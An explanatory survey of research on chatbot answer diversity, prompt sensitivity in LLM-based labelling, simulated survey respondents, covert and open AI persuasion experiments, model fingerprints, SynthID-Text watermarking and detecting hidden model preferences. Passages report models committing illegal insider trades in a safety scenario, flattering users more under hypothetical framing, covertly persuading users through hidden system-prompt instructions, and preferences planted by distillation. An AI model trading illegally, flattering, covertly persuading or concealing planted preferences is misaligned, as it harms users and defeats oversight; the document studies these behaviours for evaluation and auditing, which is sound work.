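*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compares the range of models' answers with what people would otherwise read. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 of IssueBench's templates. A program split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers processed up to 40 pages per topic from a Google search the same way.

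They measured diversity as the exponential of the entropy:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. Four equally common claims give a D of 4. If one claim makes up 97% and three others 1% each, D is only 1.2, because the rare claims hardly ever appear.

Search averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was about 16% less diverse than search, though ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) gives 18.7% for both comparisons. The true gap is probably larger, because the responses covered a larger share of the models' claims than the search pages did of the claims available online.

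Diversity rose with newer versions in every model family except Qwen, and models that received search results with the prompt gave more varied answers. Smaller models were more diverse than larger ones, but that is not necessarily an advantage, because the measure also counts false claims, which small models may make more often.

A reader may learn more from one chatbot answer than from one web page, but many people who ask a chatbot will get the same common claims, while people browsing the web open different pages. In a further test of eight countries, these claims matched the English Wikipedia more than the local-language Wikipedia for five countries, and the local-language version was not a significantly better match for any of the eight.

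### What a single essay can't show

A reader can notice a strange statement, like Grok's remarks about South African farms, in a single text. But an essay that recommends moderate hygiene contains nothing odd, and no reader expects 350 words to cover hand washing, advertising and religion as well. Each of the nine human writers also left out most of these arguments, but unlike the model's essays, theirs left out different ones. A reader can only discover this by comparing many essays.

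Counting stances, as IssueBench did, wouldn't reveal the gap either. On Times questions with two clear sides, 49.7% of the human essays supported the proposal, as did 49.6% of the models' essays when the researchers asked for variety. Yet each model missed about half of the human arguments. Checking facts wouldn't reveal the gap, since every claim in a narrow set of answers can be true. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) therefore proposes measuring the range of valid answers and explanations that a model gives, separately from its accuracy.

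Measuring that range requires a list of what the model could have written, and nobody has one for most issues. Somebody also has to decide which omissions matter. Kim and colleagues did not judge the quality of the arguments, and some that only one person made may be weak.

Others are ordinary policy options. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, one of the four human writers wanted to raise entrance fees. None of the five models made this its main argument, even when the researchers asked for variety. All five proposed restricting access through reservations, which none of the human writers did. Someone who read one of those essays could judge whether reservations were a good idea, but would have no reason to notice that the essay was not about fees.

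## Research findings that depend on one prompt

Kim and colleagues compared thousands of arguments by having a model decide which ones matched. IssueBench also used a model to classify its essays, and social scientists now use models to label speeches, news articles and survey answers. These models need prompts too, and if a prompt's wording slants the labels, it also slants every count and comparison that researchers make with those labels.

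In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model labelled the stance of texts about abortion. It labelled 37.1% of them "against" with a prompt that emphasised safety, and 53.9% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The correct figure was 67.5%. Both prompts were reasonable choices, and a researcher who tried only one would not have known that the other gave a different result.

### Wrong conclusions from reasonable settings

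Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often choices like these lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks with human labels from 21 published social science studies, and had 18 models label the same texts at temperature zero. They used 199 prompts, five to seven per task. About a third of the prompts were paraphrases written for the experiment. The models produced 13 million labels.

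Baumann and colleagues used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. In one task, the models labeled sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher might use those labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The team ran every test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and treated the human result as correct.

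| Source of the labels | Found a difference that wasn't there | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The study's main figure, a 31% risk of a wrong conclusion with the strongest models, is an average of two error rates. GPT-4o's labels led to the wrong conclusion for 26.3% of the hypotheses without a real difference and 36.0% of those with one, an average of 31.2%. The smallest Llama model's labels were barely better than random ones.

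Wrong conclusions were most common when the result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, where changing a few labels can change the outcome. But even labels with an accuracy score of 93% carried a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion on one task.

This can happen when the mistakes fall mostly on one group. Suppose two groups of 1,000 texts each contain 500 favourable ones, and a model mislabels 80 favourable texts, all from the same group. Its labels are 96% accurate, but they put the favourable share at 50% in one group and 42% in the other, a highly significant difference. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the same point about a school reading programme. When different models scored the pupils' essays, the estimated effect of the programme changed substantially, and a model's agreement with human scores did not reliably predict the direction or size of its error.

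These risks apply to GPT-4o and other models of its generation, and newer ones may do better. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts that the human labellers disagreed on, so the models were not tested on the most ambiguous cases.

### Picking the setting that gives the desired result

A researcher who wants a particular result can try several models and prompts and report only the one that produces it. This resembles p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Baumann and colleagues use the term LLM hacking for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether intended or not. To find out how easy deliberate LLM hacking would be, they counted the hypotheses for which at least one combination they tested gave a wrong result.

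| Wrong result | Any of the 18 models | Only the seven best models |
|---|---|---|
| A significant difference where there is none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| No significant difference where there is one | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| A significant difference in the wrong direction | 68.3% | 19.9% |

Many of the reversals therefore depended on weak models, which a reviewer might question. The 19.9% is also much lower than if errors were spread evenly. Seven models with five prompts each make 35 combinations, and each combination reverses about 5% of the real differences. If these reversals were independent, 83% of the real differences would reverse under at least one combination. The actual figure is about a quarter of that, so the errors must be concentrated on certain hypotheses, while most real differences keep their direction with any good model.

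The table doesn't show how much of this a researcher could achieve through wording alone, because both the model and the prompt varied. In a separate analysis, Baumann and colleagues found that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in errors. They considered only whether a prompt included examples and whether it was detailed or brief. All the predictors together explained 15% of the variance, so two paraphrases of a prompt could still give different results.

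Human labels protected best against false differences. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false differences was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers simply added human labels to the model's. However, small samples miss more real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk of error was about 20%.

### An error that more essays can't reduce

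Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes a way to calculate how uncertain a result is before anyone relies on it. The framework, called total evaluation error, adds up the variation from every part of a measurement, much as the grammar experiment separated issue, wording and sampling. Its full formula has ten terms, for sources such as the choice of test questions, the wording of the prompt, the model that judges the answers, and combinations of these. For one model that writes essays about one issue, a simplified version needs only two:

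Var(mean) = σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(noise)/(N × V)

Here V is the number of prompts and N the number of outputs per prompt. σ²(prompt) is the variance between the averages for different reasonable prompts, and σ²(noise) is the variance between outputs from the same prompt. More outputs per prompt reduce only the second term, so reducing the first requires more prompts.

Suppose that a model writes 10,000 essays from one prompt template and 60% of them favour a tourist tax. Suppose also that the percentages from equally reasonable templates have a standard deviation of 5 points. The usual formula for the standard error includes only sampling noise and gives √(60 × 40/10,000), or about 0.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 61%. Including the variance between templates raises the standard error to 5.0 points and widens the interval to between 50% and 70%.

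| Design | Prompt term | Noise term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 10,000 essays | 25 | 0.24 | 5.0 points |
| 1 prompt, 1,000,000 essays | 25 | 0.0024 | 5.0 points |
| 10 prompts, 1,000 essays each | 2.5 | 0.24 | 1.7 points |
| 100 prompts, 100 essays each | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.7 points |

The narrow interval is correct for someone who only wants to know what this template produces, such as a company that will never use another, but it is too narrow for a claim about the model's stance on the tax. To estimate the 5 points, a researcher needs to run several templates and compare their averages to see how much the wording changes the result.

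In IssueBench, V was 1,000 for the way of asking but only 1 for the neutral name of each issue.

When Messing applied the full framework to safety ratings and to labels of political texts, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from a single judging model and prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average across all the judges and prompts. Collecting more data made the problem worse because it narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the result for one judge and one prompt.

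### Where wording made little difference

The 5 points in the illustration are assumed, and wording mattered far less in some of Messing's data. Three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses from the AILuminate safety benchmark were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, while the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

That small share is the effect of wording averaged over the judges. Another 12.4% of the variance came from wordings that affected the judges differently, for example by making one stricter and another more lenient. These effects partly cancel out when there are several judges, but a researcher with only one judge would see them as ordinary prompt sensitivity. Messing varied the instructions for judging the responses, not the requests that produced them, so the result is evidence about labelling rather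 than essay writing.

Wording also had little effect on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt, which didn't ask the model to answer with a letter. Many of the responses to it broke off before reaching an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%, which could have made the model look extremely sensitive to wording because of one flawed prompt.

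### Correct answers that the scoring misses

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that many reports of prompt sensitivity result from how answers are scored. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Some common scoring programs look for an answer in a fixed format. Others ignore the written answer and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Either kind may mark a correct answer wrong if the template leads the model to phrase it in an unexpected way.

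The researchers therefore also had another model compare each answer with the correct one by meaning. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under the original scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the other model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for this second result, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation. The correct figure is presumably 1.7.) The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On maths problems, the original scoring did as well as the judging model because the scoring program could recognise different ways of writing the same result.

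Hua and colleagues then asked people to check a sample of answers. For 73% of the questions, the model's answers to the 12 templates were either all correct or all wrong. For the other 27%, the wording affected whether the model was right, even though its average score barely changed. Many individual answers can therefore change while the average stays stable, as happened when researchers varied the temperature in political questionnaires.

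This criticism applies less to studies of stance. A program is unlikely to misread a rating from 1 to 7, as used in the grammar experiment. Essays need a judge, and an unreliable one could create false differences between prompts. But if two prompts really lead to different positions, a better judge will still find the difference.

### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models and found larger effects, though mostly from untidy text. It changed the questions in popular benchmarks without changing the correct answers, either by paraphrasing them or by adding typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or irrelevant context. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each type.

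| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding with symbols or blank lines | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm except in GPT-5, possibly because a model had written them in standardised language that was easier for other models to process. The table shows the worst result from each group of changes, so some of the harm it shows is due to chance.

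Small drops can still change a comparison between models. A single type of change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues calculated that changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They describe these shares as upper limits because they ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of wording from sampling noise.

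On MMLU, the share was more than half, while Messing's figure for the same benchmark was 2.7%. The two studies used different changes and different models, and they also calculated different things. Romanou and colleagues' figure is about single answers, while Messing's is about the average score. Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and the other 10 depend on the wording, with an even chance of being correct. Wording then accounts for about 20% of the variance in single answers. But the total score stays close to 85 with every wording because the changes mostly cancel out, so Messing's percentage would be much lower.

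Messing's kind of figure is more useful to a researcher who averages over many issues, while Romanou and colleagues' kind is more useful to someone who reads a single essay.

### Simulated survey respondents

When researchers use models in place of survey respondents, the effect of a prompt can depend on what the researchers measure. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models basic facts about 340 people from a 2022 US survey, such as age, education and party. The models predicted whether each person thought vaccines were safe and how confident the person was in the government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. Six versions of the prompt placed the party first, last or in the middle, and were written either casually or like a formal survey record.

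Huang and Lee made 24 comparisons between these versions. In 23 of them, the changed prompt improved agreement between the predictions and people's real answers, and seven of these improvements remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. For example, putting the party first in a formal prompt raised agreement on government oversight by 0.18 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparisons reuse the same prompts and people, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it appears. In eight of the 23, the predictions became more spread out but no closer to the real answers.

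The same changes affected the overall distribution of answers differently in each model. On average, the formal prompts made Claude's distribution for the oversight question less realistic, but did not do so for the other two models. A researcher who chose the formal prompt because it predicted individuals better could therefore have got a worse estimate of public opinion.

The choice of model had a larger effect than any of the wordings. In the real survey, 4% of the 340 people disagreed that vaccines were safe. With the basic prompt, Claude predicted that 34% would disagree, and GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would.

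### The same temptation under different company names

Wording can also affect tests of whether a model is safe to use. In a scenario published in 2023, the model manages a struggling company's investments and receives an illegal tip about a coming merger. The test measures how often the model trades on the tip. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, changed names, punctuation and phrasing in this scenario. They tested seven models on 36 altered versions and ran each version 300 times.

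For three of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, the rate of illegal trades ranged from about 0% in some versions to between 70% and 88% in others. Changing only the company's name from "Meridian Partners" to "Phoenix Asset Management" raised Llama's rate from 43% to 88%. With 300 runs for each name, sampling noise would typically account for a difference of only 3 or 4 points. The Claude and GPT models almost never traded on the tip, whatever the wording.

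Changes in phrasing had a greater effect than changes in formatting. But some of the rewritten scenarios were not strictly equivalent because they also altered small facts, such as turning a 7% loss into an 8% loss. Changing the company's name is the cleanest comparison because the name is irrelevant to the decision.

The same organisation, the Aithos Foundation, later found that the published text gave unusual results. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* describes 200 rewordings of different lengths, each run 100 times. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in more than 85% of runs with the original text but only 1% with much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. The researchers suspect that Llama had seen the scenario and the bad behaviour in its training data and was imitating it. Alternatively, the much shorter versions may have left out some of the pressure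 to trade illegally. Versions of about the original length also led to more violations than the much shorter ones, which fits either explanation.

In a smaller five-day project in mid-2026, participants in an AI safety training programme looked for similar effects on honesty, persuasion and flattery in 14 models. They tested 26 variations of seven prompts, including changes of format, tone and framing. The results were mostly inconsistent. More capable models were not clearly more stable, and bigger changes did not have clearly larger effects. They ran each variation only four times. For a yes-or-no result from one prompt, that gives a standard error of up to 25 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a substantial effect.

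One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, did consistently make the models flatter the user more. The effect was weaker in more capable models, although that trend came largely from a few older Llama models. Calling a situation hypothetical also changes what the user is asking, so the effect is not purely due to wording.

### Varying the prompt on purpose

Preregistration, or publishing a study's plan before collecting data, can help prevent researchers from choosing a prompt that gives the result they want. It offers little protection in studies that use language models, because a researcher can secretly test prompts on a model before registering the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to running their study on the next suitable model to be released.

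Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with a known answer. In one, models had to identify AI-written texts among scientific reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. In the other, the models compared the food that people had eaten on two consecutive days, and the second day should have been lower in calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings. When a combination produced a false result with one model, it did not produce one with the next model in about 73% of cases. In their own preregistered test, six of seven false results disappeared with the new model.

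Some of these results would have disappeared anyway. In the food task, a combination counted as producing a false result if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 comparisons. A model guessing at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so the next attempt after a false result would fail about 69% of the time. The method also can't help an honest researcher who happened to pick a slanted prompt, since the study would still depend on that one prompt.

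A proposal called opinion fuzzing addresses this problem by asking several models the same question in four to 20 wordings, with a range of assigned roles, such as an expert or a sceptic. The name comes from fuzzing in software testing, where programmers feed a program many varied inputs to find faults. The user then examines how the answers vary, for example whether one phrase always leads to more optimistic forecasts. In a more elaborate version, a model looks for such patterns in the first 50 answers and uses most of the remaining budget to investigate them.

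Testing several prompts and models may not reveal a bias they all share. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) notes that researchers who compare several prompts can only find the best of a limited set that reflects their own intuitions. Models also often share the same lean, as they did in IssueBench, so twenty wordings and five models could agree closely on a slanted answer.

For short answers, the cost is low. At the prices listed in the proposal, 400 requests of 650 tokens each, with answers of 250 tokens, would cost about $3.80 with Claude Opus 4.5, $1.33 with GPT-5 and $0.11 with DeepSeek V3.2. That is too much trouble for a casual question, but little for a forecast or a published finding. Judging long texts in several ways costs more. In Messing's safety data, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using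 five prompts and eight repetitions with the same three judges reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

In the tourist-tax example, generating 1,000 essays from each of ten templates costs no more than generating 10,000 from one. The extra work is writing nine more templates and checking that they all ask for the same thing.

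## Whether readers and statistical tests notice a slant

Few readers will run ten prompt templates to check a generated text for slant. They have one text and their own judgement, and a slanted text does little harm if they can see the slant. Two large experiments published in 2026 tested this, and their results look contradictory at first.

### Suggestions that took a side

Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University asked 2,582 people to write a short essay on a disputed question. Many of them had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had instructed it to favour one side.

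In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of the tests, and could accept them with the tab key. A third read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote unaided. On a five-point scale, people who had seen the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's side than the first group. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

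About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the unaided group to begin with. The second experiment handled this problem better, because the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with the assistant, now running on GPT-4, shifted from their earlier opinions towards the side its suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions did not change.

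In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view," and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That sentence takes a side, yet roughly three quarters of the people with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. Some may have agreed with that phrase because the arguments seemed reasonable, even if they saw that the arguments were one-sided.

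### When warnings help

The Cornell researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Scientific American).

Warnings did help when a chatbot argued openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a model that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that such models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side. The notice reduced the change in opinion by 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

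The 48% is an average of percentage reductions. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead, they got about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction is closer to a quarter than a half, though both averages are uncertain.

A chatbot's argument comes from somebody else, so a person who has read a warning can discount it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, another 2026 study, a chatbot persuaded people less when they thought it was biased against their party, which fits this explanation. An autocomplete suggestion, however, completes the writer's own sentence. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, and that a warning might have to appear next to each suggestion to work. But the warnings, topics and models all differed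 between the studies, so any of these could explain the contrast.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Grok's remarks about South Africa raised the question of what a subtler change to a system prompt could do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with their own chatbot. They recruited registered voters in three US states, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

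For 1,422 people, the researchers added a paragraph to the system prompt with instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, but only briefly and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without this paragraph. One of them (632 people) also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

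Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The Cornell result looks less surprising beside these figures when all three are on a five-point scale:

| How people met the slant | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Suggestions while they wrote an essay on the issue (Cornell) | almost 0.5 points |
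| One conversation with a chatbot that argued openly (Velez and colleagues) | 0.49 points |
| Occasional remarks from a chatbot over eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | 0.05 points |

Opinions shifted by about the same amount in both cases, even though most of the Cornell participants did not notice the slant and the people in the open conversation clearly did. The questions and models differed, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that attention to the issue matters more than whether the persuasion is hidden. In both cases people spent several minutes on a single question and gave their opinion right afterwards.

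The hidden instruction rarely got that much attention. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. When the subject came up, the sentences that named it had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

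Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people the argument reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Timing may also matter. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099. Who fell into this group depended on what people chose to talk about, so that figure is only suggestive.

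In a smaller test on the same platform, the researchers hid the chatbot's instructions but not the topic. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had told either to be positive or to give a balanced view. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks of remarks about basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

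People who request an essay on a tourist tax are in a similar position, because they chose the topic and the slant is in the text they asked for. The eight-week experiment is therefore good evidence that a company gains little by inserting opinions into unrelated conversations, but weaker evidence about slanted answers to direct requests. Such requests are a minority. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues during one week in September 2026.

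It is also unclear whether small effects add up. Karell, senior author on the Yale experiment with history summaries, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment did not show effects growing over time, but most participants had seen the argument only a few times, if at all.

### What readers do notice

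People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction noticed the slant a little. On five-point scales, they rated the chatbot 0.12 points more biased than the control group did, and agreed 0.13 points more that it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it.

Readers notice much more when they compare texts. For Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business page, both groups saw this lean in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. Adding a simple request for neutrality to the prompt made the answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans.

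These people had an advantage over ordinary readers because the researchers told them to look for a slant and gave them a second answer to compare. Their judgements measure how slanted the answers seemed to them, not how far the answers departed from the evidence.

### How many essays a comparison needs

A statistical test also works by comparison. Suppose a developer rewords a template, and the share of favourable essays on the tourist tax rises from 50% to 53%. The number of essays needed from each version is approximately

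n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 0.50 and 0.53, the first factor is about 7.85, the second 0.499 and the divisor 0.0009, so n is about 4,350 essays from each version.

| Shares to tell apart | Essays needed from each version |
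|---|---|
| 50% and 65% | 170 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 53% | 4,350 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of essays needed to detect it. Even an attentive reader who sees five or ten essays has practically no chance of noticing a three-point shift.

The eight-week experiment had the same limit. Its estimate of 1 percentage point had a standard error of 1.36 points, so the true effect could have been anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7. By the standards used in the table, a study with that standard error can reliably detect only shifts of about 3.8 points or more. Detecting a 1-point shift would have required some 37,000 people instead of 2,566. The researchers did find a small effect on their main measure, which averaged three questions with five possible answers each. A finer scale often helps because a yes-or-no count misses any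 movement that doesn't cross the midpoint. Rating essays from strongly against to strongly for could have the same advantage over counting how many are favourable.

All these calculations assume two groups. With essays from only one template, there is nothing to compare, and generating more of them would not reduce the error from using one prompt.

A large, consistent batch can mislead readers. If a model writes 10,000 essays about a tax from one prompt and all of them support it, someone who reads a few hundred may conclude that the case for the tax is overwhelming. But the agreement mostly shows how that model responds to that prompt. It is weaker evidence for the tax than agreement between 10,000 people who had thought about the question separately.

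Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors send chatbots the same prompts over time and check whether the answers become more politicised. This would supply the second group of answers needed for a comparison, if somebody had saved the earlier ones. The auditors would also have to decide what to count, because counting only stances can miss a change in the reasons given for them.

### Telling models apart by their words

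One way around this problem is to have a program search for any difference. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) had several models continue a million web pages from the first 50 characters of each. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to guess which model had written a text.

With six public models, the classifier was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Some of the clues were easy to understand, such as the symbols that one model used for headings. These models had learned from different data, so differences in their writing were to be expected. Suzuki and colleagues therefore trained their own small models on the same 100 billion tokens. They compared three at a time that differed in only one setting:

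| What differed between the three models | Correct guesses (33.3% by chance) |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the model) | 49.4% |
| Random seed | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (how strongly training keeps the parameters small) | 43.0% |

The random seed set the model's starting values and the order of the training texts. Both detectably affected the output, although they are irrelevant to what a model should write. A simpler classifier that only counted words and parts of words did almost as well on the models with different seeds, at 44.5%, so most of the difference was in how often the models used certain words.

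A 46% success rate is poor for a single text, but combining guesses across many texts from the same model makes identification more reliable. If each guess is independent and the wrong guesses are split evenly between the other two models, the correct model would receive the most guesses about 98% of the time after 100 texts.

This method needs many labelled texts from every candidate model. Suzuki and colleagues used up to a million per model. They also found that the traces faded as training went on, and they doubt that differences in word frequency cause practical problems. The same method could compare essays from two prompts, but telling the two sets apart wouldn't prove that either was slanted, since the classifier might be relying only on a difference in how often a word like "levy" appears.

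### A pattern that needs a key

Some developers put an invisible pattern into text on purpose, so that they can later recognise it as machine-written. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. It leaves the model as it is and changes only the random draw of each token:

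1. The program combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a random-looking number.
2. That number determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. There are several sets of scores, one for each round of a tournament.
3. The program draws candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, the token with the higher score wins, and a random choice settles ties.
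4. The winners meet in the next round, which uses the next set of scores. The last token left goes into the text.

Suppose a sentence begins "A tourist tax would", and the model gives "boost" 60% and "burden" 40%. In a single round with two candidates, if "boost" scores 1 and "burden" 0, "burden" wins only when both candidates are "burden". That happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so "boost" rises to 84%. With the scores reversed, "boost" needs both places and falls to 36%. If the scores are equal, it stays at 60%. Averaged over all the possible scores, the result is

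¼ × 84% + ¼ × 36% + ½ × 60% = 60%

so the watermark favours neither word on average.

To detect the watermark, a program with the key recalculates the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and watermarked text more. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, so a text of 200 tokens gives 6,000 scores. If the scores are independent, the average for an unmarked text will typically be within 0.0065 of 0.5, and will reach 0.52 or more by chance in about one text in a thousand. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, points out that a false alarm can label a person's own work as AI-generated, so the standard for accusing someone should be strict.

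Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark on live traffic by sending some users' requests to a watermarked version of Gemini and an equal number to the ordinary one. Across nearly 20 million responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, both well within chance. In a separate test, people compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions side by side and found no significant difference in quality, although a program with the watermark's key can detect the pattern.

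The detector needs the key, a reasonably long text, and real choices between tokens, but it doesn't need the model. Greedy decoding leaves no room for a watermark because the candidates would all be the same. Paraphrasing weakens the watermark, and text from developers who don't use the system has none.

The 60% in the example is an average over many different scores, but the same key and the same four tokens always produce the same scores. With 30 rounds, one of the two words would usually end up with most of the probability. If 10,000 essays all reached "A tourist tax would" under one key, most of them would probably continue with the same word, and the key would have determined which. Dathathri and colleagues report that this version somewhat reduces the variety between responses. They tested quality but did not test stance, so it is unknown whether a watermark ever slants real essays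 this way. Such a slant would require a forking token that repeatedly follows the same four tokens.

### Looking at the probabilities

Estimating a model's probabilities from sampled texts takes many texts. If a single word determined an essay's stance, someone who could see the word's probability could tell 53% from 50% by checking it once under each prompt, instead of sampling 8,700 essays. Real essays are more complicated, but the probabilities can still contain information that a few texts don't show.

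*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find preferences that somebody has hidden in a model. The researchers first made a version of a small Llama model that preferred owls, by training it to match the probabilities of a copy that was instructed to name the owl as its favourite animal. The training texts had nothing to do with owls. They made another version that preferred the soft drink Fanta. The first model usually named the owl when asked about animals but wrote much like the original on other subjects, so an auditor who didn't know what to ask could easily miss the preference.

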